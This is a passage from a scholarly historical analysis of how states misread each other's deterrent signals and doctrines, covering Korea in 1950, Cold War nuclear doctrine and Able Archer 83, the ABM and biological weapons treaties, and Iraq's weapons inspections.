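In July 1950, China began massing troops in Manchuria, across the Yalu from North Korea. In late September Nie Rongzhen, the acting chief of staff, told the Indian ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar, that China would not sit by while the Americans came up to its border. According to Panikkar's memoirs, Nie granted that American bombers could wreck Chinese industry and that atomic bombs might kill millions, but he was sure the Americans could not defeat China on land. Shortly after midnight on 3 October, Premier Zhou Enlai summoned Panikkar and warned that China would resist if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, but would not object in the same way to South Korean troops. India passed the warning to Washington, because China and the United States had no diplomatic relations. American troops crossed the parallel a few days later.

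Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, distrusted Panikkar and thought him too close to the Chinese government. He also pointed out that China risked nothing by sending a private message it could later disown. He told his colleagues that if the Chinese wanted to join the poker game, they would have to put more on the table. It was reasonable to ask for a signal that carried some risk for China, and the demand had nothing to do with military doctrine.

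However, China had already backed its threats with an army. Twomey argues that American analysts saw the Chinese signals, but that a wide range of military leaders, not only MacArthur, gave little credence to threats based on People's War. Two assessments from just after the crossing support him, because both discounted China's infantry for its lack of air or naval support. On 12 October the CIA judged that Chinese ground forces, without air and naval support, could intervene effectively but not necessarily decisively. Three days later, MacArthur told President Truman on Wake Island that there was very little chance of Chinese intervention. He thought that only 50,000 or 60,000 men could get across the Yalu and that, without an air force, they would be slaughtered if they advanced on Pyongyang.

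The CIA also thought, independently of doctrine, that the best time for China to intervene had passed. In August, the UN force had held only a corner of the peninsula around Pusan, and a Chinese attack might have driven it into the sea. Since China had not attacked then, the CIA expected it to keep giving only covert help. This inference was sensible if China's aim was a North Korean victory. But if China feared an American army on its border, it had little reason to fight until October. The CIA's mistake here concerned China's threat model, so even an analyst who fully respected Chinese infantry could have made it.

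### American threats and the Chinese decision

The United States relied mainly on air and atomic power to deter China. In August it sent atomic-capable bombers to Guam, and the news reached the American press. Truman also tried to reassure the Chinese. In a broadcast on 1 September, he said he hoped the Chinese people would not be drawn into fighting Americans, whom he described as their friends.

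Twomey finds that Beijing repeatedly disregarded American threats of bombing and nuclear attack because it thought so little of nuclear weapons. But Mao's private papers include a telegram to the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, drafted on 2 October, in which he said that China must be ready for the United States to bomb its cities and industrial centres and attack its coast. He also wrote that an American corps had 1,500 guns of 70 millimetres or more, while a Chinese army of three divisions had 36. Twomey cites this telegram as the key evidence that China could not tolerate any American presence in North Korea, but it is also an informed discussion of American strengths, which is unexpected under his theory.

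Mao apparently never sent this draft. The Russian archives contain a different message from the following day, which said that China would not send troops for the time being. Several of Mao's colleagues opposed intervention. When Stalin hesitated to provide air cover, Mao suspended the preparations on 12 October, and the party leadership did not confirm the decision to fight until the next day. China's leaders would hardly have paused over air cover if they had thought American air power was worthless.

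China's leaders seem to have received the American threat, expected a large war and decided to fight anyway. They may still have underestimated how heavy their losses would be. Twomey reports that the losses surprised them and forced them to reconsider their strategy. This supports the part of his theory about misjudging military strength more than the part about missing signals.

After the main Chinese force began to cross the Yalu on 19 October, China began hiding the strength it had previously advertised. Around the end of the month, Chinese troops routed an American force at Unsan and then pulled back. Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu* explains this as a way to lure the Americans north, away from their supplies, and notes that China used the same sequence of attack, halt and renewed attack against India in 1962. General Charles Willoughby, MacArthur's intelligence chief, dismissed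 the battle as unimportant. On 24 November MacArthur told the American ambassador in Seoul that there were only 25,000 Chinese troops in Korea, when there were about 300,000. They attacked the next day.

An officer whose own doctrine taught him to press an advantage could easily take the Chinese withdrawal at Unsan for a sign of weakness, so the American error fits Twomey's theory. But the error is poor evidence about failed deterrence, because by then China wanted the Americans to underestimate it.

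### Taiwan

After losing the civil war, the Chinese Nationalists retreated to Taiwan in 1949, and the Communists planned to invade the island. On 27 June 1950 Truman ordered the Seventh Fleet to prevent an attack. Although only a small part of the fleet arrived at first, China put off the invasion indefinitely.

Twomey thinks this weak signal worked because both sides had similar ideas about amphibious warfare. He thinks China had learned some of these ideas late in the civil war. In October 1949, for example, it landed about 9,000 men on the island of Quemoy without enough boats to reinforce them, and lost nearly all of them. Burbach emphasises that many Chinese naval officers had studied abroad and understood that American air supremacy made a landing impossible.

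The American signal was stronger than the number of ships in the strait suggests, because the largest navy in the world backed them and China had hardly any navy at all. The fleet could also sink an invasion force, whereas Chinese troops in Manchuria did not physically stop anyone from crossing the 38th parallel. China did not need to share American doctrine to see that its transports would be sunk. Delay was also easier for China to accept over Taiwan, since it could try to take the island later but could not wait long if it wanted to keep American troops away from the Yalu. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of doctrine as well as it first appears to.

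Twomey finds no misperception in the Taiwan case. China did judge the fleet's strength correctly, but it may have misread American intentions. Truman presented his order to the fleet as a way to keep the war from spreading, and told the Nationalists to stop their own attacks on the mainland. Zhou called it armed aggression against Chinese territory. China's leaders came to see American actions in Korea and Taiwan as part of one plan against them. The fleet deterred an invasion of Taiwan, but its presence probably also made the American advance in Korea look more threatening a few months later.

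### Explanations that do without doctrine

China's entry into the war may have been impossible to deter, though NIPP treats it as a failure of American deterrence. The historian Chen Jian argues that Mao leaned towards intervention from the summer, partly to raise China's revolutionary standing abroad and mobilise its people at home. If so, China might have entered the war even if American officials had understood Zhou's warning better. Beijing's hesitation in October counts against the strongest version of this argument. Mao was probably inclined to intervene well before American troops crossed the parallel, but their advance helped him win over reluctant colleagues.

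Twomey accepts that doctrine was not the only cause. He writes that there was little chance of avoiding war by the time the United States tried to deter China, because the security dilemma was so acute. Yet he leaves out the American decision to enter the war in June because no Chinese threat could have changed it, so little could be learned about coercion from it. By that standard, little can be learned about coercion from the outcome at the Yalu either, although the documents can still show how each side judged the other.

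Another explanation is that MacArthur's command distorted the intelligence, but this explains more about the defeat in late November than about the decision to cross the 38th parallel. In early October, most officials who did not depend on MacArthur judged no better, and both Acheson and the CIA doubted that China would enter in force. MacArthur's staff bore more responsibility by November. Cohen (1988), in *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950*, describes Tokyo's intelligence staff briefing "anxious listeners" from the Army General Staff on 16 November, as the UN force prepared its final push to the Yalu. Some officers in Washington were evidently worried, but the offensive went ahead.

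The failure may also have been more general. Rose (2001), in *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*, points out that North Korea's invasion in June had already surprised American leaders. The North Koreans attacked with Soviet-made tanks, a kind of force that American officers understood well, so an unfamiliar doctrine is unlikely to explain that surprise. Ovodenko (2007) tests psychological theories, including biased assimilation (the habit of fitting new information to old beliefs), against the American reaction to the Chinese threat. He finds that some theories predict what the Americans did better than others, and thinks that only more archival research can settle the matter.

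American aims also changed. In June the United States fought to restore the border, but after Inchon it set out to unify Korea. A Chinese reading of American intentions that was correct in July would have been out of date by October. An American promise to stop at the Yalu was also hard to believe, because the United States had just abandoned its previous limit. Fearon describes a similar problem, in which a declining state has difficulty trusting a rising rival's promises.

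Speakers at a conference reported by the International Council on Korean Studies (ICKS, 2025) called the US crossing of the 38th parallel a critical misjudgement that enlarged and lengthened the war. Most Chinese now regard their country's entry as a success, but a minority believe that it deprived China of the chance to take Taiwan and that Mao later erred by sending his army south across the parallel. Both armies extended their aims after a victory despite their opposite doctrines, which suggests that success can cause escalation whatever doctrine a military holds.

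### How much three cases can support

The pattern of outcomes is weak evidence by itself. Suppose doctrine made no difference and two of the three attempts at deterrence were going to fail anyway. Any of three pairs of attempts could have been the ones that failed, so chance alone would produce Twomey's pattern one time in three. Adding his two Middle Eastern cases lowers this to one in ten, but only if the period that ended in the 1967 war counts as a success. Both figures assume that the cases are independent, which they are not, because China crossed the Yalu in response to the American advance.

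Most of the support for the theory therefore has to come from the documents on each decision. They are good evidence that American leaders underrated Chinese infantry because it lacked the weapons those leaders valued, but much weaker evidence that China fought because it misunderstood American power.

Burbach finds the evidence suggestive but wants a larger set of cases. He asks, for example, whether doctrines differ more often on land than at sea, and whether long-standing rivals learn to judge each other's strength even when their doctrines differ. We cannot answer the second question from the events of 1950, because the People's Republic was less than a year old when the war began, whereas the Soviet Union and the United States had four decades to study each other.

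## Soviet and American nuclear doctrines in the Cold War

The Soviet Union and the United States studied each other's forces and exercises for four decades and still disagreed about what a nuclear war would be like. Since the Cold War ended, historians have used Warsaw Pact archives, declassified American files and interviews with retired officers to compare what each side believed with what the other was planning. Their work has clarified much about doctrine, but scholars who have read many of the same documents still disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared an American attack in November 1983.

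### Two ideas of nuclear war

Much American thinking rested on the idea that mutual vulnerability, or mutually assured destruction, kept both countries safe. In the 1970s American planners put more emphasis on limited nuclear options, plans to strike a few selected targets and hold back the rest of the arsenal. They hoped that a small strike would be a more believable threat than an all-out one, and that both sides might stop before destroying each other's cities. Soviet military thought gave more weight to damage limitation, or destroying the enemy's weapons so that fewer land on one's own country. This makes pre-emption attractive, because striking first destroys weapons that the enemy is about to use.

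The case for pre-emption depends on how many lives it would save. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country would lose 100 million people if the enemy struck first and F million if it struck first itself, and that q is the probability that the enemy is about to attack. Waiting would lead to an average of 100q million deaths and pre-empting to F million, so pre-emption saves lives on average only if q is above F/100. Planners who believe in mutual vulnerability expect striking first to help little. If they put F at 95, they would have to be more than 95% sure of an attack to justify pre-empting. Planners who think a first strike could limit their country's deaths to 40 million would have to be only more than 40% sure. A doctrine of damage limitation therefore makes warning of an attack more valuable and a false warning more dangerous.

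Snyder (1977) argued in *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a RAND study, that limited nuclear options conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs, so Soviet leaders might not share American notions of restraint in choosing targets and weapons. An American president could order a small strike as an invitation to stop, and the Soviet leadership could take it as the start of a full war. The Soviet beliefs were part of what Snyder called strategic culture: the beliefs, emotional responses and habits about nuclear strategy that people in a country's defence establishment learn from one another.

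Snyder cautioned that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that even deep beliefs can change slowly as technology changes, and that leaders in a crisis respond to the situation as well as to doctrine. The last point makes his argument hard to refute, since he could have attributed Soviet restraint to the situation. In *Information and Perception in Limited Strategic Conflict* (1976), also written for RAND, Strauch expected the Americans to adapt more flexibly in such a conflict and the Soviet leadership to decide more steadily. He too doubted that a war of this kind would be much use to either country.

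Soviet leaders interpreted limited options very differently from the Americans who designed them. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, quotes a speech to Warsaw Pact leaders by Yuri Andropov, who became the Soviet leader in November 1982. He said the Reagan administration intended its new missiles for future wars, and he connected them with doctrines of "rational" and "limited" nuclear war and with American claims that one could survive and win a long nuclear conflict. He also said it was difficult to tell blackmail from a genuine readiness to take the final step. Andropov wanted his allies' support against the American missiles, so he may have exaggerated his alarm.

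### Team B and the Soviet officers

American officials argued in the 1970s about whether Soviet doctrine revealed Soviet aims. In 1976 the Ford administration let outside experts, known as Team B, independently assess Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the panel on objectives. His panel accused the government's analysts of mirror-imaging by assuming that Soviet leaders accepted mutual vulnerability as many Americans did. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders took the idea of winning a nuclear war seriously and were seeking superiority.

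The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) sides with Team B. It credits the team with exposing other faults, such as looking at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation and ignoring Soviet culture and politics. However, the organisers had deliberately chosen members known for a gloomy view of the Soviet threat, so their gloomy conclusion was unsurprising. The panel also had weak grounds for inferring Soviet aims from doctrine, since a state that fears attack has as much reason as an aggressive one to want fewer warheads hitting its cities.

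For *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a Pentagon study carried out at the contractor BDM, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) asked Soviet officers after the Cold War what they had planned. They interviewed Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of the General Staff, and General Andrian Danilevich, who wrote the General Staff's basic reference work on war planning, among others. They also interviewed Americans, including Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser. In his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) compared the Soviet testimony with declassified American intelligence estimates.

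The BDM researchers found, according to a summary republished by the History News Network, that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Moscow's fear of an American first strike. An account of a 1972 exercise suggests that the Soviet leadership of the 1970s was much less eager for nuclear war than Team B supposed. During the exercise, officers told Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet leader, that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industrial capacity. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), a general who was present recalled that Brezhnev trembled when they asked him to push a button, and wanted to know whether it was definitely an exercise.

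The testimony gives the American pessimists more support on doctrine itself. Viktor Surikov, who had worked on Soviet missiles for over thirty years, thought that the basic Soviet posture was pre-emptive. General Valentin Varennikov recalled that in the 1983 exercise Zapad-83, Soviet forces practised striking first after learning that the enemy's leaders had decided on a surprise attack. The pessimists were therefore largely right that the Soviet military prepared to pre-empt. They had less support for their conclusion that it wanted or expected to win a nuclear war.

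Surikov believed much the same about the United States. He told Hines that American strategy was to strike first in a crisis to limit the damage, and that Hines was either ignorant or lying if he denied it. Hines acknowledged that American analysts had compared the damage the United States would suffer if it struck first with the damage if it did not. A Soviet officer who knew of these calculations had some reason to worry, although they don't prove that a president would have acted on them.

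### The search for signs of an attack

A government that hopes to pre-empt an attack needs to learn early that the enemy has decided to launch one. In 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that their main task was to detect preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting programme was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The senior Soviet commanders of the 1980s had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941, and new American weapons seemed likely to leave them less time to react.

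The Pershing II missiles that NATO planned to put in West Germany from late 1983 particularly worried Soviet leaders. The United States announced a range of 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow. Soviet specialists estimated 2,500 kilometres, and Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov called the missiles a means for a "decapitation strike", one that kills the leadership before it can respond. Andropov expected them to arrive in about six minutes, compared with thirty for missiles launched from America.

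In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations abroad a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers were to find out where Western leaders would go in a war, check the stocks of blood banks and watch church leaders. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) lists further indicators, including unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers. The National Security Archive concedes that many of the indicators were very poor, but thinks others, such as activity at missile depots, might have given real warning.

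The February instructions also warned that an attack would probably be disguised as manoeuvres. The Soviet Union had used exercises this way before it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, so its planners could easily imagine NATO doing the same.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said KGB stations had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Such reports were weak evidence of danger, but a reader in Moscow who forgot this rule might have taken each one as confirmation of a threat.

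Miles argues that RYaN was too immature to cause a panic in 1983. The KGB housed it in a research institute, where scientists were still trying to build a computer system to analyse the indicators, and the final list of 292 indicators came only in 1986. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German officials in October 1983 that the fundamental decisions had not yet been made. The Archive cites the same talks as evidence for the opposite view, because Kryuchkov also said that some officers abroad already had to report every two weeks. These claims are compatible, because KGB officers were already collecting signs of an attack and sending them to Moscow even though the computer system was not ready to use.

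### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons without deploying armies. In 1983 it took place from 7 to 11 November, at the end of much larger manoeuvres called Autumn Forge. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then attacked West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Eastern Europe, then with an all-out attack when the strikes failed to stop the advance.

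The exercise came at a bad time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and in October the United States had invaded Grenada. American officials knew that Soviet leaders were on edge. According to Miles, the National Security Council kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

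Soviet forces nevertheless raised their readiness. American signals intelligence, described in documents published by the National Security Archive in 2021, indicated that the Soviet 4th Air Army was preparing to use nuclear weapons immediately. Western intelligence also reported that Soviet forces had moved nuclear weapons to delivery units and stopped all flights except intelligence missions. Viktor Yesin, who was responsible for medium-range SS-20 missiles at the headquarters of the Soviet rocket forces, recalled that they went on combat alert and received news of the exercise every six or eight hours.

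Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and decided not to raise American readiness to match it. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later approved of his decision but, in a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, called it "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him or his fellow officers how Soviet thinking had changed.

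In January 1989, shortly before he retired, Perroots set out his worries in a letter, *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989). He explained that decision-makers found it hard to believe that such a "benign" exercise could have caused a serious Soviet reaction. Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021) quotes his remark that Western intelligence collectors saw peacetime without even ripples of crisis, while the Soviets may have seen something quite different. He was also unsure what he would have advised had he known more at the time. His ignorance may have helped to keep things calm, because an officer who knew that Moscow feared an attack might have thought it prudent to raise the American alert as well.

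### A near miss or a routine exercise?

Perroots's letter led the advisory board to investigate, and the board reported in February 1990. Its staff re-examined American intelligence records and interviewed British and American officials. The board concluded that key Soviet leaders had genuinely believed the United States was seeking a superiority that might lead to a sudden nuclear attack, and that the United States might have inadvertently put relations on a "hair trigger". It found that Soviet commanders may have been seriously concerned that the exercise was cover for an attack, but admitted that it was hard to tell how deep this concern was. The board also criticised an American intelligence estimate of May 1984, which had held that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict.

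Miles thinks the 1984 estimate was right. He draws on records from several former Warsaw Pact countries, which the board did not have. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance and wrote that its nuclear escalation did not reflect NATO's actual assessment of the world. Soviet officers monitored the communications NATO would use to release nuclear weapons, and expected to recognise a real order. The Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body, held an emergency meeting after the airliner disaster, but on 15 November it discussed only domestic matters. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the NATO scenario reached the use of nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders would have been unlikely to end it then if they had feared a real attack under cover of the exercise.

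The Archive replies that the Politburo's minutes may not record the important discussions, because Andropov was seriously ill and governed from his hospital bed. Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits.

The Archive's best evidence comes from the Soviet military. Eight days after the exercise, Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming difficult to distinguish from a real deployment for aggression. This could have been propaganda against the new American missiles. A confidential General Staff journal repeated his warning in February 1984, which is stronger evidence because the journal was not written for foreigners. However, it attributed part of the warning to "Western military observers". The Archive suggests that this phrase let a Soviet analyst criticise his own military indirectly, but offers no evidence for this.

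Part of the dispute is over how much fear can be inferred from an alert. In the earlier example, planners who believed in damage limitation would have to be at least 40% sure of an attack before pre-empting. Raising an alert is a far less drastic step, and might seem sensible even if the chance of an attack were only 1%. The alert could therefore have come from a small worry or a great one, and doesn't show that anyone came close to launching missiles. The Archive itself says there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch. Some Soviet officers probably did take the possibility of an attack seriously, though the case for this would be stronger if fewer of the sources led back to Gordievsky. Perroots wrote that Gordievsky's reports gave him a more frightening view of 1983, and Perroots's letter then prompted the board's inquiry. The intercepted signals are independent of Gordievsky, but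 they only indicate what Soviet units did, not why.

Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's account but doubts that Able Archer was a good test of how leaders behave in a nuclear crisis, because Soviet observers were familiar with the exercise and had expected it. He thinks a false alarm in September 1983 may be more revealing. A Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the warning. His superiors accepted his judgement at once, apparently because they thought an attack was unlikely.

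The argument continued after the intelligence on the 4th Air Army came out in February 2021. Miles (2021) restated his case the following month in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, while Fraise and colleagues (2023) judged in *Able Archer* that only further research could determine how close the two sides had come to war. That research has since become harder because a federal appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release Perroots's letter in 2024, and the State Department then reissued its documentary history without the Able Archer records, as the National Security Archive reports.

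### What the witnesses remembered

Both sides of the debate often use the same witnesses. Miles cites the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who wrote that Soviet leaders did not expect a surprise attack. The Archive points out that Dobrynin made a probable exception for Andropov. Both also quote Andropov telling the East German security minister in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. Miles leaves out Andropov's next words, "Maybe I am wrong." Miles also quotes Yesin as saying that Soviet commanders knew NATO was only holding an exercise, while the Archive includes Yesin's reservation that they could not fully rule out a strike.

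A Soviet officer could truthfully say he had never heard of Able Archer and still have worried about it, because Soviet officers generally called the whole series of exercises Autumn Forge. Akhromeyev told an interviewer in 1990 that he did not remember Able Archer, but he also called Autumn Forge one of NATO's most dangerous exercises. He added that in 1983 he had thought the United States might start a war, though he felt no immediate threat of one.

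Interviews like these are good evidence of how the Soviet military worked, but they cannot prove what anyone believed on a particular night. By the time they were interviewed, the witnesses knew that no attack had come, so their earlier fears may have seemed foolish or been easy to forget. Danilevich said the KGB might have overstated the tension because it was generally incompetent in military matters, and Akhromeyev accused Gordievsky of inventing stories to improve his standing in the West. Both may have been right, but General Staff officers had an interest in appearing calmer and better informed than the KGB. Andropov, whose beliefs mattered most, died in February 1984 and left no memoir.

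The archival record is incomplete. The KGB's files have never been generally open to historians. The historian Vojtech Mastny notes that the East German security service shredded many papers in late 1989 but kept those that made its agents look competent or peace-loving. The surviving East German files may therefore show less alarm than the full set did.

### Leaders and intelligence agencies

Leaders and intelligence agencies in the same government may judge a rival's intentions by different evidence. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examined British assessments of Nazi Germany and the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union. She found that leaders relied on their existing beliefs and on vivid personal impressions, especially from meeting their counterparts. Intelligence agencies relied on counts of the rival's military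 capabilities, which they had spent years learning to collect. Neville Chamberlain's meetings with Hitler misled him, but Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped him see that Soviet policy was changing.

The American reaction to the events of 1983 fits the first half of her finding better than the second. In October Reagan watched a television film about a nuclear attack on a Kansas town and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. A week after Able Archer he wrote that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it. The officials who wrote the May 1984 estimate reached a calmer conclusion, but they based it on their interpretation of recent Soviet behaviour as well as on weapons counts.

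Torigian notes that Reagan sought a more stable relationship with Moscow partly because he believed there had been a Soviet war scare. If Miles is right, Reagan overestimated how much Soviet leaders feared an attack that autumn, and the mistake made him more conciliatory.

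## Misreading in arms control treaties and inspections

Arms control talks and inspections should make misreading less likely, because governments that negotiate have to tell each other some of what they fear, and governments that accept inspections let a rival check part of what they do. The results in the Cold War and in Iraq were mixed, partly because people judged treaties and inspections by the same beliefs that had misled them before.

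### Missile defence at Glassboro

In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met President Lyndon Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued for limiting defences against ballistic missiles. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), American officials had never before made that case to Soviet leaders.

McNamara thought that anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) would fuel the arms race. If the United States wants to be sure that 200 warheads would get through after a Soviet attack, and Soviet defences can stop half of those that arrive, the United States will build 400. If a warhead also costs less than the interceptors needed to stop it, the Soviet Union has spent more than the United States and is no safer. This reasoning holds only if each side insists on being able to destroy the other. A government that hopes to limit the damage of a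 war might still want an interceptor that saves a city, even if it costs more than the warhead it stops.

Benjamin Read later summarised the talks in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. Kosygin said that offensive weapons were a much greater cause of tension than defences. He asked what mankind could gain from banning ABMs if both countries could still build offensive weapons. (Read's text has "defensive" instead of "offensive" here, apparently a slip.) Kosygin was also shocked that McNamara had said in a speech that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and accused the Americans of a "commercial approach".

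Some of this apparent clash of doctrines was simple misunderstanding. Kosygin said he would agree with McNamara if the talks covered offensive and defensive weapons together, and both Americans answered that they had meant this all along. In a conversation that August, published by the National Security Archive, Ambassador Dobrynin said he thought the large audience had inhibited McNamara, who had been much more convincing when the two men talked privately. Dobrynin also indicated that the Soviet government had debated the question at length, so Kosygin's reply may not have represented a single Soviet view.

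On the second day, Kosygin said he saw little chance of disarmament while the Vietnam War continued. He could have held this view whatever he thought about missile defence.

### Did Soviet doctrine change?

In May 1972 the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each only two defended sites. Soviet interests had changed since 1967, so the treaty is not clear evidence that Soviet leaders had come to accept McNamara's reasoning. In 1967 the United States had many more long-range missiles, and a limit on defences alone would have preserved its lead. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in launchers, and an interim agreement signed with the treaty froze launcher numbers. This largely met Kosygin's objection. The treaty also restrained an American missile defence programme that might have outpaced the Soviet one.

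An American commentary from 1968, republished as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), had already argued that Soviet generals would never have approved arms talks unless they believed they had reached parity. This was an inference from Soviet behaviour, made without access to Soviet deliberations, but it fits the timing.

American motives were also mixed. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together in the ABM negotiations. The National Security Archive (2021) likewise concludes that both superpowers sought a strategic advantage and that neither would accept an inferior position. The American signature therefore doesn't prove a settled belief in mutual vulnerability either.

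If Soviet doctrine had changed, Soviet war plans after 1972 should have relied less on destroying American weapons before they could be used. The testimony that Hines collected suggests they did not, because officers described a pre-emptive posture and recalled practising it as late as 1983. Soviet political leaders may have changed their views more than their generals did, but changed interests are enough to explain the treaty. An American analyst who took the Soviet signature as proof of a shared doctrine would have been mirror-imaging.

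### The Biological Weapons Convention

Analysts could count missile silos and large radars in satellite photographs, but they could not see what was growing in a laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States both had a veto.

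President Nixon had renounced the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas (2012) tell its history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992.

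Some of those who ran the programme thought they were keeping up with an American one. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding Soviet agents false reports of a secret programme. If so, the United States helped create a misperception that endangered it.

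However, this belief probably does not explain the programme as a whole. Scientists like Alibek learned about American intentions largely from superiors who needed them to keep working and had budgets and careers to protect. The belief may have justified a decision that Soviet leaders had made for other reasons.

Visits did not settle the matter. The Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, and British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They found equipment that seemed excessive for civilian work, but their hosts said it was for vaccines and defensive research. When Alibek toured American sites that December, what he saw persuaded him that the American programme was over. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted the delegation to report evidence that it continued. In 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to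 further visits, but these broke down within a few years, before Western experts had entered Russia's main military biological laboratories.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical, and it faults Washington for overlooking violations to protect the negotiating process. This general argument fits this case well, but it fits missile defence less well. There, both superpowers gave up weapons they might have wanted because each gained something from the other's restraint.

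### Iraq's incomplete confessions

Western governments had underestimated a real Soviet programme for years, but they overestimated Iraq's weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and made relief from economic sanctions depend on its cooperation with inspectors. When an American-led force invaded in 2003, Iraq had no such stocks left.

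*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) uses tapes and documents captured in the 2003 invasion of Iraq to trace how the Iraqi leadership dealt with inspectors. In 1991 Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, persuaded him to declare only what the inspectors already knew. Saddam had most of the remaining weapons destroyed in secret, along with records that could have proved their destruction. When inspectors produced new evidence, Iraq admitted a little more. American officials called this pattern "cheat and retreat".

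Once Iraq had begun with denial, telling the truth became risky. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) points out that both new revelations and continued denial made the lifting of sanctions unlikely. The scholar Gudrun Harrer, quoted in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), gives the example of a filament-winding machine that the inspectors seemed to have forgotten. If Iraq had then declared it, they would have asked what else was missing. Iraqi officials also feared that a disclosure would anger Saddam even when he had authorised it.

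In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and talked to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. Iraqi officials locked boxes of weapons documents in a henhouse on Kamil's farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. According to a later CIA assessment that Pauly quotes, Iraq was genuinely trying to come clean while saving face, and it stopped major concealment that year. But the disclosures included biological bombs and warheads that surprised the UN, and Western analysts concluded that Iraq was very good at hiding things.

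This conclusion weakened the evidence from later searches, so Iraq's confession made its later innocence harder to demonstrate. To illustrate with invented numbers, an analyst might think there is a 50% chance that Iraq has a hidden programme, and a 70% chance that a year of inspections would find one if it existed. If the inspectors find nothing, her estimate that Iraq has a programme should fall to about 23%. If she lowers the chance of discovery to 20% after learning how much Iraq had hidden before, the same empty search would reduce her estimate only to about 44%.

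*Misreading Intentions*, a 2006 CIA review of the agency's own error on Iraq, faulted analysts for not considering how events looked to "a paranoid dictatorship". The National Security Archive (2012) obtained the review. A passage quoted by Time describes how Iraq's clumsy but genuine steps towards openness had seemed to confirm that it would conceal evidence. Little new information came in after inspectors left in 1998, and another review published by the CIA found that analysts had relied heavily on earlier material and on old, untested assumptions. The presidential WMD Commission found no sign that intelligence agencies had distorted the evidence.

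The American and Iraqi governments also had different threat models. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes an American campaign to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and reports that the CIA used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. The inspectors wanted access to presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts noted that he might fear for his regime.

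### What Saddam intended, and what caused the war

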